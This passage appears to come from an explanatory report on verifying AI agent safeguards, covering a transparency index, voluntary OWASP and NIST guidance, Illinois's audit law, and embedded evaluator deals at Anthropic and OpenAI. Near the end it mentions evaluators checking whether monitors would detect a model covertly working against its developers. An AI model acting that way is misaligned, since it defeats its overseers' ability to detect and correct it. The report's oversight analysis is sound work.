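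The Index requires evidence only that a provision exists. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents. A blank entry means they found no public information, so some of the other 21 agents may have sandboxes that nobody has described. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments.

A complete entry can also mislead. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but counting the fields would not reveal that its sandbox was off by default. HubSpot disclosed that a security company had tested its Breeze agents for weaknesses, but it published neither the method nor the results, so readers can't tell what the agents withstood.

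Published guidance helps an organisation decide what to check. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for agents and a cheat sheet of countermeasures. TechRadar considers these useful as a checklist but too general to produce a comparable score. It describes the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as higher-level because it covers how an organisation governs risk and doesn't grade sandboxes. Both the OWASP guidance and the NIST framework are voluntary, and a company can adopt either without showing outsiders that its safeguards have blocked any action.

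Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of developers that had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only US AI law with such a requirement and notes that the auditor must have access to all necessary materials.

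It is less clear whether the audit requires proof of operation. Each developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must include practices to ensure that the developer implements it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check of compliance with the Act's framework requirements, which an auditor might do largely by reading records. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, a summary written before the governor signed the bill, says that auditors must also evaluate whether internal controls are working. That would be hard to judge without tests or good operating records.

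The developer also writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. If the framework contains few commitments about agent sandboxes, the auditor may have little to test. The law covers catastrophic risks at the largest developers, so it wouldn't apply to a retailer that connects an agent to its own database.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems, could in principle obtain the best evidence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said that such evaluators could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, but acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report.

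Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the arrangement that followed in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. These terms allow METR to look for proof that controls work but don't require it to test any particular one. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited access.

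OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access much more restrictive than promised. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which employees they speak to.

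Parts of the pilot do test whether safeguards work in practice. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers. METR recently helped OpenAI stress-test a monitor, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this work but objects that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

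That is a serious omission, because a test of a monitor doesn't show whether staff will stop a run after an alert. An evaluator would need to follow some real alerts from detection to response and talk to the staff who handled them. Apollo can talk to selected employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

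Publication terms have improved since June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control, according to people familiar with the talks. No law backs these arrangements yet, so either company could narrow them again.

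A business choosing an agent can ask the vendor for the date of its last containment test, the configuration and paths it tested, the number of forbidden attempts, and the time from alert to halt. With the vendor's permission, it can also try a few harmless forbidden actions in a trial account. It will have to repeat them in its own deployment, where the agent has different tools and real credentials.
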